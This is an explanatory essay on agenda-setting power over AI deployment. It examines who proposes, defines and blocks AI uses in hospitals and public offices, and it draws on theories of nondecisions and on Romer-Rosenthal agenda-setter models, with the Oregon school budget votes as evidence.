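# Who Decides Which Problems AI Systems Are Aimed At

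## What it means to aim an AI system at a problem

Every organization that uses artificial intelligence has to decide which problems to use it on. A tax office may use it to look for fraud, a city to answer questions from business owners, a hospital to read scans or chase unpaid bills. An organization's deployment agenda is the set of problems for which it seriously considers using AI. Agenda-setting power is the ability to decide which problems and options others get to consider. Most arguments about AI are about whether existing systems are accurate, fair or safe, and they start after somebody has already chosen the problem.

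Imagine a hospital that can afford one AI project and has three proposals. The outpatient manager wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. Some ward nurses want to find patients whose pain nobody is treating. The finance director wants to send bills faster and have insurers reject fewer of them. All three problems are real, but the hospital has much better data for two of the projects. Its scheduling system records every missed appointment, and its billing system records every rejected claim and the amount at stake. Untreated pain is recorded much less often, because recording pain is usually the first step in treating it.

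In practice, US hospitals have expanded their use of predictive AI fastest in billing and scheduling. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national hospital survey for the federal health technology office. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. Forecasting how inpatients' health will develop remained the most common use. Pain is not among the six uses in the results, though a hospital with a pain model might have ticked "monitor health". A survey like this also cannot distinguish hospitals that considered and rejected a pain project from those where nobody raised the idea. Political scientists use the word nondecision for keeping a grievance or alternative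 from reaching the point of decision, which a list of uses would not show.

### The stages of a project

Guides to AI projects divide the work into different numbers of steps. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for civil servants from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, has twelve. The *Responsible AI Guide* (2025) from CHAI, a US coalition of clinicians, technology developers and patient advocates, has six. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) has eight decision points for hospitals. All three start with the problem and reach the main tests of the model around the middle, at step seven of twelve, four of six and five of eight.

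Before any of this, somebody has to notice a problem, in a form that reaches people with a budget. A hospital's missed appointments appear as a percentage in a monthly report, whereas pain is seen on a ward at night. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI methods in scientific research depend on numerical signals and so push projects toward problems that people can quantify, leaving problems with little data untouched. The argument seems to apply fairly well to hospitals, although it is an argument and not a measurement.

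The hospital then has to decide whether AI is a suitable response. More frequent nursing rounds might find more untreated pain than a model would, and two extra clerks might clear the billing backlog. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat this decision as the first point at which the people affected should have a say, since the answer may be to use no technology at all. But organizations often adopt AI under pressure to stay ahead of the technology, without a specific need in mind, as Newman-Griffis (2024) observes in *AI Thinking*. In *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, emergency physicians recommend a vetting procedure whose first question is whether a given tool solves "a real, unaddressed ED [emergency department] problem". That question will screen out useless products, but it won't help a hospital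 identify problems for which nobody has made a product.

If the answer is yes, the team has to turn the problem into something a model can learn. The target variable is the measurable quantity that a model is built to predict or improve. For the outpatient manager, it is simply whether the patient came. When nobody can measure the goal directly, the team picks a measurable stand-in, called a proxy. For pain, the proxy might be the pain score in the nursing notes or the number of times a patient asked for medication.

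Developers train the model to predict what the hospital's records contain, and the usual accuracy test compares its predictions with those same records. Neither step measures the gap between the records and what the hospital cares about. Suppose 100 patients are in serious untreated pain and the notes mention it for 60 of them. A model that flags 54 of those 60 has found 90% of cases according to the test, but only 54% of the patients in pain. If it also flags ten of the 40 whose pain nobody recorded, the test counts those ten as false alarms, and a team that tunes the model to the test will train it to stop flagging them. Kim and colleagues describe a similar effect for kidney disease and mental illness, where a useful model can look inaccurate on the past records of a disadvantaged group that doctors have underdiagnosed. A flawed model can also look accurate. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024)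 includes a case study, based on a real audit, of a model that used past healthcare costs as its proxy for health need and scored minority patients as less needy than equally sick patients from the majority.

The next step is to set the constraints: which records the system may use, how many false alarms staff will tolerate, and what happens after the system flags a case. This last choice can matter more than the model. Kim and colleagues cite a published case in which a clinic considered using predictions of missed appointments to double-book the patients most likely to miss them, and the assessment found that this would worsen health inequities. The clinic could instead have used the same predictions to decide which patients to call or offer a lift.

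The hospital must also buy the system or build it. A vendor is a company that sells or gives an AI system to the organization that will use it. Procurement is the set of rules and steps a public body follows to acquire goods and services from outside, and private hospitals use the same name for similar processes. Buying changes the order of the stages, because the vendor has already chosen a target, possibly years before this hospital noticed its problem. An earlier outline by CHAI (2024) puts the decision to procure, build or partner in the first stage, before any design work. Most hospitals buy. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the vendor of their electronic health records, while 50% used models of their own (many did both). The records vendor does not necessarily decide what a hospital uses AI for. Billing uses were more common in hospitals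 that got their models only from other companies or their own staff (73%) than in hospitals that used the records vendor's models (58%).

Deployment also involves choices, mostly about who gets the system first. Checking the system comes last. In 2024, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI tested at least some models for accuracy, 74% tested for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored models after introducing them.

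By then, many decisions have been made. A reviewer who finds the appointments model inaccurate or biased can ask for retraining, a different threshold or withdrawal. But the reviewer usually takes the target as given, and does not consider whether the money should have gone to pain or whether more nurses would have been better than a model. Leslie and colleagues describe the stages as a cycle, and a team that withdraws a system can go back to planning, but the budget has been spent and staff have rearranged their work around the system.

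Some reviewers do try to assess the earlier stage at which a team states the value of its project and formulates the problem. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a prototype that covers this stage. Several of its criteria for the stage concern documentation, and they give the top grade to a team that has recorded all its decisions and outcomes. A hospital could earn that grade by fully explaining why it chose billing, but the record would include the nurses' proposal only if someone had thought to write down the alternatives.

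### Who can propose, define and block

In the Turing Institute workbook, Leslie and colleagues use the term agenda-setting power for what happens at the planning stage. They define it as the power that one person or organization holds over another by setting an agenda which the other "must follow". The powerful actor limits the other's options to those it finds acceptable, tolerable or desirable. They also claim that people who control resources too often hoard this power, at odds with democratic governance and public consent, though the workbook is a training text and does not set out to measure this. The definition is useful because it describes a relation between parties. A finance director has little of this power when setting only the finance department's priorities, but a lot when those priorities determine what the nurses can ask for.

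The term "agenda-setting" also refers to two other subjects. Media researchers study which AI issues newspapers and broadcasters cover, and whether the public comes to see those issues as important. Other researchers study how AI systems, such as the software that ranks posts on a social network, influence what people think about. Either kind of influence could affect a hospital indirectly, for instance if executives read a great deal about one kind of product, but neither subject concerns who decided what the hospital's own system is for.

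That decision involves three powers, often held by different people: proposing a use, defining its target, and blocking it. Blocking is the weakest in one respect, because it can stop a proposed use but can't put another in its place. If nurses refuse to work with the billing system, for example, their refusal doesn't get them a pain project. The table lists the routes open in principle to each group, but doesn't show how often anyone succeeds by them.

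| Actor | Propose a use | Define its target | Block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Train some abilities and leave others | Choose data, labels and objective | Decline to build, or restrict uses by licence |
| Investors | Fund firms that pursue certain problems | Press for measures that track revenue | Withhold money |
| Vendors | Pitch finished products | Fix the target before the customer arrives | Refuse to sell, or drop a product |
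| Executives | Put projects on the list | Approve the measure of success | Refuse the budget |
| Public officials | Fund programmes, invite bids | Write the specification | Refuse approval |
| Staff | Report problems from daily work | Advise, if someone asks | Decline to use the system |
| Legislators | Fund or require a use | Set legal duties and limits | Prohibit a use |
| Affected people | Complain, campaign | Take part in consultations | Sue, protest, withhold consent |

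*Avoiding “shiny objects” and heeding “red flags”* (Glover, Pachamanova and colleagues, 2026) describes technology purchasing at a US academic medical centre with about 1,200 beds. In 2024 the centre had an average of 120 projects in its planning pipeline, not all of them AI. Staff scored each project on criteria that included its problem statement, strategic fit, risks, compatibility with the health records system, and costs and benefits. About 20 people, including top executives, attended each IT committee meeting. One executive said of the committee that handles purchasing that "they say no more than yes", because resources are limited and a mistake can waste $20 million and four years. The nurses' pain project would have to enter that pipeline before anyone could approve or refuse it. Scoring projects on compatibility with the records system also favours products that the records vendor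 already sells.

There is less evidence on who gets proposals that far. In the interviews for *Insights on the Current State and Future Outlook of AI*, department and institute heads appeared to be the main drivers of adoption, though this varied by country and profession. Of 36 respondents at US health research institutions in *Environment Scan of Generative AI Infrastructure for Clinical and Translational Science* (2024), 22 reported that decisions on adopting generative AI were made from the top down. The sample is small, but the two findings are consistent with department heads pushing for proposals and a central body choosing among them.

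Patients mostly have an advisory role. *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology* describes a radiology department at a large British teaching hospital, where an AI board of clinicians, scientists, managers and IT staff works alongside a separate patient and public group. Kim and colleagues involve patients at several points, but in their definitions senior leaders "make decisions", while patients receive care and "provide insights on their experiences". Staff have more leverage than their formal position suggests because, as *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) points out, the person who is supposed to use a tool may not use it, even under pressure from the organization.

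### How general-purpose models divide the choice

So far the hospital has been choosing among systems trained for one task. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks that its developer did not individually choose. This splits the choice of problem among at least four parties. The developer decides which abilities to train. A firm adapts the model into a product, such as an assistant that drafts clinical notes. The hospital licenses the product and decides which staff may use it and which records it can access. A nurse then chooses a specific task by typing a request.

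In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) see the move from single-task to general-purpose models as a shift of control to outside companies, because data collection and development, which typically stay inside the organization for single-task models, usually move to the provider. This contrast fits hospitals less well, since most already got their predictive models from a vendor. The new part is that someone with no budget or engineering skill can choose a task.

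This may let more people set the agenda. The nurse could ask the assistant to go through the ward's notes and list patients who mention pain and have no treatment ordered. Nobody would have to write a business case or win a place among 120 projects. A test of AI research agents suggests that a short instruction can change which problems they work on. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the same model chose questions about computer caches and document retrieval when its instructions named computer science as the field, and questions about societal problems after the researchers changed one sentence. But the agents kept using a small set of well-documented public data. Whoever wrote the instructions chose the area, and the available data largely determined the questions within it. All five of the final runs used a single setting, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

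There are stronger reasons for doubt. Rystrøm and colleagues call the "democratisation" partial because such systems are easy to use but give limited control over their behaviour, and because many run on cloud hardware that the user's organization does not own. The nurse's search works only if the developer trained the model to read clinical notes well, the product firm allowed such requests, and the hospital connected the assistant to the records. Any of the three can prevent this use, perhaps without knowing that anyone wanted it.

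The split also makes it harder to say who is responsible for a badly chosen use. New York City chose to advise business owners with a chatbot built on models that other companies had trained, without enough testing for that purpose. The chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

Choosing a task for oneself is also different from setting an agenda for others. The nurse's list of patients directs one person's attention for an afternoon, but it does not oblige the hospital to hire a pain specialist, change the measures executives review each month, or run the same search on other wards. The proposal would have to go back to the committee and compete with billing for any of that to happen.

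## Theories of power over what comes up for decision

To find out who holds power in the hospital, a researcher could read the IT committee's minutes and count whose projects won. The political scientist Robert Dahl used roughly this method to study 1950s New Haven, Connecticut, in *Who Governs?* (1961). The long argument over the book produced much of the vocabulary that researchers now use for power over agendas.

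### Counting who wins

Dahl was responding to Floyd Hunter and C. Wright Mills, who had argued that small elites ran American cities and the country as a whole. He complained that neither had tested this claim on specific decisions. He thought a proper test needed a clearly defined elite, a fair sample of important decisions on which that elite disagreed with other groups, and evidence that it regularly got its way.

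In New Haven, Dahl studied decisions in three areas: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. As Lukes (2005) describes in *Power*, Dahl recorded for each decision who had initiated the winning proposal, who had vetoed other people's proposals, and who had made proposals that failed. He counted the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. These people differed from area to area, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. He also thought that politicians' concern about the next election gave voters indirect influence, and that almost any dissatisfied group could find someone in politics to speak for it.

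This method records who proposed and who blocked, but only for proposals that somebody made. In the hospital, it would show whether the finance director usually beats the outpatient manager, but the nurses would not appear in the count if nobody had put the pain project forward. Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that critics have been unfair to Dahl, whose book used this count as only one of six measures of influence and also discussed political myths, dominant values and rules that favour one side. That seems right, as the weakness lies more in counting wins than in Dahl's understanding of power.

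### Issues that never come up

E. E. Schattschneider had already described what such a count would miss. In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) he wrote that every political organization favours some kinds of conflict and suppresses others: "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." He called this the mobilization of bias, meaning rules, routines and values that regularly favour some issues and keep others out. Nobody has to intend the bias. The hospital's better records on billing than on pain would be enough to produce it, whatever its executives care about.

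Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used this idea to criticize Dahl in "Two Faces of Power" (1962). Stone (2006) notes that they offered a third position, distinct from both Hunter's elitism and Dahl's pluralism. They argued that power has a second face because a person or group can confine public decisions to matters that do not threaten them.

One of their examples was the Citizens Action Commission, a body of business leaders and other prominent residents that supported redevelopment in New Haven. The commission did not object to the proposals of the mayor, Richard Lee, and Dahl took this as part of his evidence that business did not dominate redevelopment. Bachrach and Baratz thought the lack of objections could equally mean that Lee proposed only what business leaders would accept. Wolfinger, who had watched Lee at work, rejected this reading in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*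 (1971) and described the commission as a group that the mayor had won over and used. He also noted that by 1966 New Haven's renewal programme came to $790 per resident, against an average of about $54 across cities. The size of the programme suggests that Lee was not timid, but it doesn't show whether residents wanted a different programme.

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued that dominant values, accepted rules, power relations or force can produce a nondecision when they "effectively prevent certain grievances from developing into full-fledged issues". They distinguished this from deciding not to act. For example, a committee that hears a grievance from nurses and rejects it has made a decision.

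In their 1970 book, *Power and Poverty*, Bachrach and Baratz redefined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. It could come as late as when officials carry out a policy. Wolfinger objected that this definition makes every victory by a decision-maker a nondecision. He has a point, and the narrower definition from 1963 is more useful for AI projects because it separates a proposal that lost from one that nobody with authority ever considered.

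### Ways of keeping an issue out

The crudest way to keep an issue from coming up for decision is force. In the American South, violence and arrests kept the demands of black residents out of local politics for decades. Force is unlikely in a hospital's IT planning, but a government could arrest people who campaign for different uses of its surveillance systems.

Threats and favours are more ordinary. A manager might warn a nurse that complaining will harm her chances of promotion, or offer her a seat on an advisory group if she drops the matter. According to Bachrach and Baratz, a threat works only if the person understands what the other side wants, sees the threatened loss as a loss, would rather give in than suffer it, and believes the threat is real. The manager's warning would probably have little effect on a nurse who already plans to leave. Their main examples of favours came from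 Baltimore, where they studied how the mayor and business leaders handled the demands of poor black residents. As Lukes summarizes the study, the leaders deflected these demands before they became politically dangerous by making certain appointments, setting up task forces and supporting some welfare measures.

People can also block an issue by appealing to existing rules. Bachrach and Baratz counted the Rules Committee and the seniority system in the US House of Representatives among the devices that kept issues from reaching a decision. The hospital could tell the nurses that AI proposals must come from a department with its own technology budget, without anyone having to express a view about pain. If the nurses then found a department to sponsor them, the hospital could change the rules, perhaps by requiring every proposal to show a financial return. That requirement would be less suspicious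 if the hospital had adopted it years earlier than if it adopted it the week after the nurses found their sponsor.

The hardest case to study is silence from people who expect to lose, which political scientists call the rule of anticipated reactions. Jordan-Zachery (2018), in *Nondecision-Making*, describes it as a weaker party making no demand, either to avoid a confrontation or for fear of punishment. Bachrach and Baratz took their example from a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. Its school administrators had grievances but kept them to themselves, although nobody had made a decision against them. They knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals.

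Silence alone is weak evidence about who has power, because powerful people keep quiet too. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle in which most of the leading businessmen favoured a law against compulsory union membership but were afraid to support it in public, and the measure failed. In Springdale, the village board gave way to residents who had gathered enough support, because it feared rival candidates at the next election.

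### Air pollution in Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson tried to study an absent issue directly in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). He compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago adopted pollution controls in 1949, and Gary only in 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and the city had a strong party organization. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party.

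Crenson argues, in an account Lukes recounts in detail, that US Steel's reputation was enough to keep people in Gary from raising the issue for years, because they expected the company to react. When activists did raise it, executives agreed that pollution was terrible and took no position. One activist later said: "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to act. Even then, the company influenced the content of the law while seldom intervening in the deliberations. Residents could propose controls, but US Steel, mostly through inaction, delayed them for more than a decade and affected how the city defined them.

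The two cities differed in both industry and party organization, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Crenson therefore used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power. A strong party also generally made it less prominent, but had the opposite effect where industry was powerful. Crenson attributed this exception to parties seeking industry's influence. Cities preoccupied with business development also tended to ignore dirty air. Similarly, a hospital that spends all its meetings about AI projects on billing may never get round to projects on pain, even if nobody objects to them.

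Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, accepted that Crenson had been ingenious, but complained that the 51 cities had become little more than statistical artifacts and argued that inaction concerns community power only if it is intentional. A more damaging objection concerns jobs. Lukes treats it as obvious that people would rather not breathe poisoned air, assuming that cleaning it would not cause unemployment. Baldwin replies that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". A steelworker in Gary might have kept quiet because he preferred dirty air to losing his job. East Chicago's steelworkers also had jobs to lose, but with several employers in town they had less to fear from any one of them. The Gary worker's silence could therefore reflect both a sensible trade-off and the company's power, and Crenson's comparison does not separate the two.

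### Shaping what people want

Lukes thought that Bachrach and Baratz had not gone far enough, because they assumed consent where they found no grievances. He argued that people may have no complaint because somebody else has shaped what they want or can imagine, through schooling, the media or control of information. In his words, "the most effective and insidious use of power is to prevent such conflict" from arising. He calls this the third dimension of power, after open decisions and control over which issues reach a decision.

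A danger of this view is that it lets outsiders tell contented people that they are mistaken about their own lives. Lukes answers that people's real interests are for them to identify, when they can choose with some independence from whoever has power over them. For evidence, researchers can look at what people do when control weakens or a way out appears. His main example is the Indian caste system. Many lower castes took up the customs of higher ones to rise in the hierarchy, and Untouchables converted in large numbers to religions that preached equality, although outsiders often believed that the lower castes accepted the hierarchy. Lukes concedes that such evidence will never be conclusive.

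He also argues that people can exercise power without knowing it, as long as they could have found out what their actions would do. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine without checking its effects exercises power over its customers, but cigarette makers did not do so before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. The same reasoning would apply to a developer whose general-purpose model reads clinical notes badly. The developer's ignorance of the need is a poor defence if a few conversations with nurses would have revealed it.

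The best-known attempt to study all three dimensions in one place is Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), about an Appalachian coal valley where a British-owned company controlled most of the land. Gaventa asked why people living in "glaring inequality" did not rebel, and found that some had. Around 1930, miners in the area fought their employers and lost, facing violence, evictions and blacklists. Later residents depended on the company and its allies for work and housing, and many avoided challenges they expected to fail. Gaventa argued that repeated defeat also changed people's beliefs, leading them to see their position as natural or their own fault. In the 1970s some residents organized over issues such as land taxes and strip mining, but officials and the company put new obstacles in their way.

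This history answers part of the objection to Lukes because it covers the same valley in periods of both protest and quiet. The evidence comes from only one valley, and Gaventa went there as a would-be activist. But the sequence is plausible, and suggests that a researcher who finds no complaints should ask what happened to the last people who complained.

*The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) proposes a fourth kind of power, which AI systems exercise when they forecast events and act on the forecasts before people reach a conventional decision. A hospital model that ranks patients by risk, for example, influences which ones a doctor considers first. The concept concerns what systems do once they are running, not who chose to rank patients by risk rather than pain, although the paper does say that leaders must ask who framed the objectives a system optimizes. It is a concept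 paper and does not measure how often AI systems pre-empt decisions in this way.

### Can anyone observe a nondecision?

Dahl's colleague Nelson Polsby made the classic objection in 1963. He wrote that for every event that occurs, there must be an infinity of alternatives that did not occur. A researcher can't study all of them, and one who picks a few may just be choosing the causes they favour. The hospital has not considered AI for pain, but it has not considered AI for parking, laundry or staff rotas either, and it would be unreasonable to conclude from this that someone suppressed those projects.

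Wolfinger added that even a convincing theory of how people would behave if left alone does not solve the problem. If they behave differently, the researcher cannot tell whether someone exercised power over them or the theory is wrong. He also thought the concept had become impossible to refute in practice, because opposite actions could all count as suppression. In Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz had counted as nondecisions both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces. They had even counted the main business association's support for racial integration, on the grounds that it helped keep middle-class and militant black residents divided.

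Bachrach and Baratz had replied to a version of this objection in 1963. They admitted that a nondecision is invisible, but said that researchers can observe the grievance and the rules and values that work against it. They later said that researchers must look for people with open or hidden grievances, and that without conflict, researchers cannot tell real agreement from enforced agreement. This is a large concession, and it brings them close to Polsby, who accepted that a missing outcome is worth studying if a significant number of people in the community wanted it.

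Lukes replies that difficulty in showing that someone exercised power does not prove that nobody did. He argues that a researcher who claims power was exercised has to justify the belief that people would otherwise have acted differently, and identify how someone or something prevented them. Crenson did the first partly by comparison with a similar city that had taken action. Even Wolfinger cites a suggestion that comparing places might help to identify non-events.

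These replies do not rescue every use of the word. They do suggest what evidence a claim about AI should have to produce:

1. Someone has documented a grievance or an alternative outside the official process.
2. An actor or a rule was able to keep it out of that process.
3. Records or witnesses show how the actor or rule kept it out.
4. Where possible, a comparable place considered the same grievance or alternative.

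The first requirement rules out the coffee project and prevents researchers from inventing demands on other people's behalf. The second addresses a confusion that Debnam found in Bachrach and Baratz, who did not separate covert control by particular people from the general bias of a system. Either can keep a proposal out, but a researcher should say which one did. The third requirement, for records or witnesses, comes from Lukes's demand for a mechanism, and the comparison comes from Crenson. A claim that meets only the first two requirements is a suspicion. Meeting the third makes it reasonably strong, and a good comparison makes it stronger.

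### The test in a hypothetical city

Suppose a city's benefits office buys an AI model that finds households receiving too much money. For three years, a local advice charity's annual reports have described families who qualify for help but do not claim it, and last spring the charity asked the office to use the same records to find those families. The charity's reports satisfy the first requirement.

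The city has a rule that every AI proposal must save money within a year. The overpayments model costs $0.5 million and recovers $1.5 million, for a gain of $1 million. The charity's alternative would also cost $0.5 million. If it found 2,000 families entitled to $900 each, the city would pay out another $1.8 million, for a total cost of $2.3 million. If it found 4,000 families, the total would be $4.1 million. Under this rule, the charity's model scores worse as it finds more eligible families. The rule can keep the charity's proposal from coming up for decision, which meets the second requirement.

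For the third requirement, the researcher finds an email in which a finance analyst returned the benefits office's form with the comment "no saving identified". The form never reached the committee that chooses projects. In a city of similar size with the same benefits, proposals can count help to residents as a gain. The committee there considered a model for finding unclaimed benefits and rejected it because the income records were out of date. This still meets the fourth requirement because the committee considered the model.

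In this city, the charity could propose a use only through the benefits office, the finance department had defined success for every project in advance, and one analyst could block a proposal without a vote. These facts seem to support the conclusion that a nondecision occurred, but they don't show that the city was wrong. It may have had good reasons to limit spending, and its committee might have rejected the charity's idea even if it had heard it.

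Small changes to the story would change the finding. If the committee had discussed unclaimed benefits and voted against them, this would be an ordinary decision. If the head of the benefits office had never filled in the form, the researcher would need evidence of the reason, such as a message telling the charity that there was no point in trying, because the head might simply have been busy. And if no family or charity had ever complained, the researcher would find nothing, even if Lukes were right that people had learned not to expect help. The test will therefore miss some real cases, but this seems acceptable because a looser test would let researchers call everything suppression.

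### Solutions looking for problems

Proposals can also fail to come up for decision without anyone keeping them out. "A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" (1972), by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, describes how this happens in organizations such as universities, where goals are unclear, people do not fully understand how the organization works, and different people attend different meetings. Four things flow through such an organization more or less independently: problems, solutions, participants, and occasions when it has to make a choice. Each occasion is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time, so the outcome depends heavily on what happens to be in it.

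The paper turned this into a computer simulation with ten decision-makers, ten choices and 20 problems, and varied who could attend to which choice and how much work each choice required. Often the simulated organization made a choice before any problem had become attached to it, or after the problems had moved on to another choice. Solving the problems was not the most common way of reaching a decision. A simulation cannot show how real organizations behave, but this one shows that a problem can stay unsolved for a long time even when nobody opposes solving it.

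In this model a solution is somebody's product, and it may exist before anyone has identified a problem for it to solve. An AI vendor's finished billing tool is an example. If the vendor calls when the hospital has unspent money and a new finance director, billing may become the hospital's AI problem, and the nurses' concern may never come up for decision.

John Kingdon adapted the idea to the US federal government in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews about health and transport policy. He defined an agenda as the subjects to which officials and people close to them are paying serious attention, which is close to a deployment agenda. He described three streams: problems, which become visible through statistics, crises or complaints; proposals, which specialists develop and discard; and politics, which includes elections, changes of administration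 and shifts in public mood. A subject has its best chance of coming up for decision during what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period when the three streams come together. People he called policy entrepreneurs wait for a window with a proposal ready, and attach it to whatever problem has officials' attention.

Kingdon's theory gives a rival explanation for many missing AI uses. The nurses may have a problem but no worked-out proposal, or a proposal in a year when the hospital has no money. This is why the test above requires evidence of how an actor or rule kept something out. But the two kinds of explanation overlap. Kingdon found that specialists drop ideas they expect to fail on cost or public acceptance, and Bachrach and Baratz saw the same silence in Springdale. Waiting for a window also takes time and money. A vendor can pay staff to keep a billing product ready for years,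 while ward nurses have to keep their proposal ready after their shifts. Over many windows, billing would tend to win even if each outcome were partly luck, and Schattschneider's term would apply although nobody had suppressed anything. Neither theory gives any one person control over the order in which options come up, whereas mathematical models of agenda control start by assuming that somebody has it.

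## Formal models of agenda control

The best-known of these models, from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), concerns votes on public spending. An official or committee, called the setter, makes one proposal. Voters can accept or reject it, but they can't amend it or propose their own. If they reject it, they get the status quo point, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. In the model, the law fixes this point in advance, and the setter knows what the voters want and wants to spend as much as possible.

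### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

A vendor selling an AI system to a single buyer can be in a similar position. In a hypothetical city benefits office, a scale from 0 (staff do everything) to 10 (software does everything) measures how far the service is automated. The office wants 4 and judges every other level by its distance from 4. The vendor wants 10.

The office wants 4. If refusal leaves it at 0, it will accept anything up to 8, which is equally far from 4, so the vendor offers 8. (The model assumes that the office accepts when it is indifferent.) If refusal leaves it at 3, it will accept nothing above 5, so the vendor offers 5. The outcome changes even though the office's preferences do not. The vendor doesn't offer 4 in either case, and a researcher who counted accepted offers would see that the office agreed but not that it preferred 4.

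In general, if the buyer's ideal is *b* and the status quo *q* lies below it, the highest offer the buyer will accept is 2*b* − *q*. Lowering *q* by one unit raises the offer by one unit, until the offer reaches the vendor's ideal. If *q* lies between the two ideals, say at 6, the buyer refuses anything higher, so the vendor's best option is to keep the status quo.

The result holds even if preferences are not measured by distance. Romer and Rosenthal's proof compares two status quo points, one of which is worse for the voters. Anyone who would accept an offer over the better status quo would also accept it over the worse one. Every offer that passes against the better status quo therefore passes against the worse one, and others may pass too, so the setter can't end up worse off.

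Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can get voters to spend on a new one, although standard cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for a new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a project so expensive that all of them would have preferred a cheaper one. How much the power to refuse helps voters therefore depends on how good the status quo is. Romer and Rosenthal also show that most voters may do better if the setter can impose some tax without a vote, because then a refusal no longer leaves them with nothing.

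### Three hypothetical purchases

Romer and Rosenthal did not study software. The cases below apply their reasoning to imaginary purchases and are not findings about real ones.

A benefits office that writes the specification takes over the setter's role. It asks for its preferred level of automation, 4, and the vendor can bid or walk away. If the service would otherwise stay at 0, a vendor that wants as much automation as possible prefers 4 to 0, so it bids and the office gets 4. This fails if the vendor has only a finished product at 8 and would lose money by rebuilding it for one customer, because the office then gets no bids and stays at 0. It also fails if the office copies its specification from the vendor's brochure.

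Competition helps the office when vendors can adjust their products. With a status quo point of 0, one vendor's offer of 8 loses to a rival's 7, which loses to 6. If each vendor would rather make a smaller sale than none, the bidding ends at 4. But if two vendors have products fixed at 7 and 9, the office gets 7. If every vendor sells tools for finding overpayments and none sells a tool for finding unclaimed benefits, competition improves only the offers on overpayments. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition between setters would remove their power or only reduce it.

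A free pilot can change the status quo point. Suppose the service is at 3 and works tolerably, so a vendor could sell the office no more than 5. The vendor instead provides its system free for a year, during which the office cuts the staff who handled cases by hand. When the pilot ends, the office can't return to 3. Refusing the contract would leave it with a backlog it considers as bad as 0, so it will now accept anything up to 8, even though it wants the same thing as before and the software need not have improved. In the original model the setter cannot change the status quo point, but here the buyer's own managers made it worse. If they had kept the staff until they decided on the contract, the vendor could still have sold them no more than 5.

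### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal had an unusually good way to test the model in Oregon. School officials there proposed a budget, and if voters rejected it, the district could raise only an amount that grew by 6% a year from a base set in 1916. This amount varied widely between districts, and current officials could not change it. In many districts it was too small to keep the schools open.

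Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. Officials could hold another vote after a defeat. All the districts eventually passed a budget, 69 at the first vote, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. The threat of school closure was real, since some Oregon districts had closed their schools for months after failing to pass a budget.

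The researchers estimated that the threat was strongest when the status quo point was below about $211 per student. Districts just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it did. The average proposal was $957. The 14.3% estimate is fairly imprecise, and its standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%.

Voters also acted as if they did not know about the state grants, averaging $229 per student, that their district would have received anyway. This made refusal look worse than it was. If they had known, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. A buyer of AI could make the same mistake by underestimating how well its staff would manage without the product.

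Other results fit the model less well. Officials who knew exactly what voters would accept would have won every vote narrowly, but 42 districts lost their first one. The theory for repeated votes predicted that officials would then ask for less, but in 16 of the 42 districts they proposed the same amount again, and in three they asked for more. Above the threshold, proposals also rose with the status quo point, whereas in the simple model a better status quo point lowers the offer. Romer and Rosenthal's theory allows either direction when turnout is uncertain. Still, the 1971 data give stronger support to the claim that a threat of closure raises spending than to the smooth relationship in the benefits office example.

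A change in Oregon's rules provided a more direct test. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected a budget kept at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The Twilight of the Setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with a worse alternative. Because the state changed the status quo point itself, the finding does not rest only on comparing districts that may have differed in other ways.

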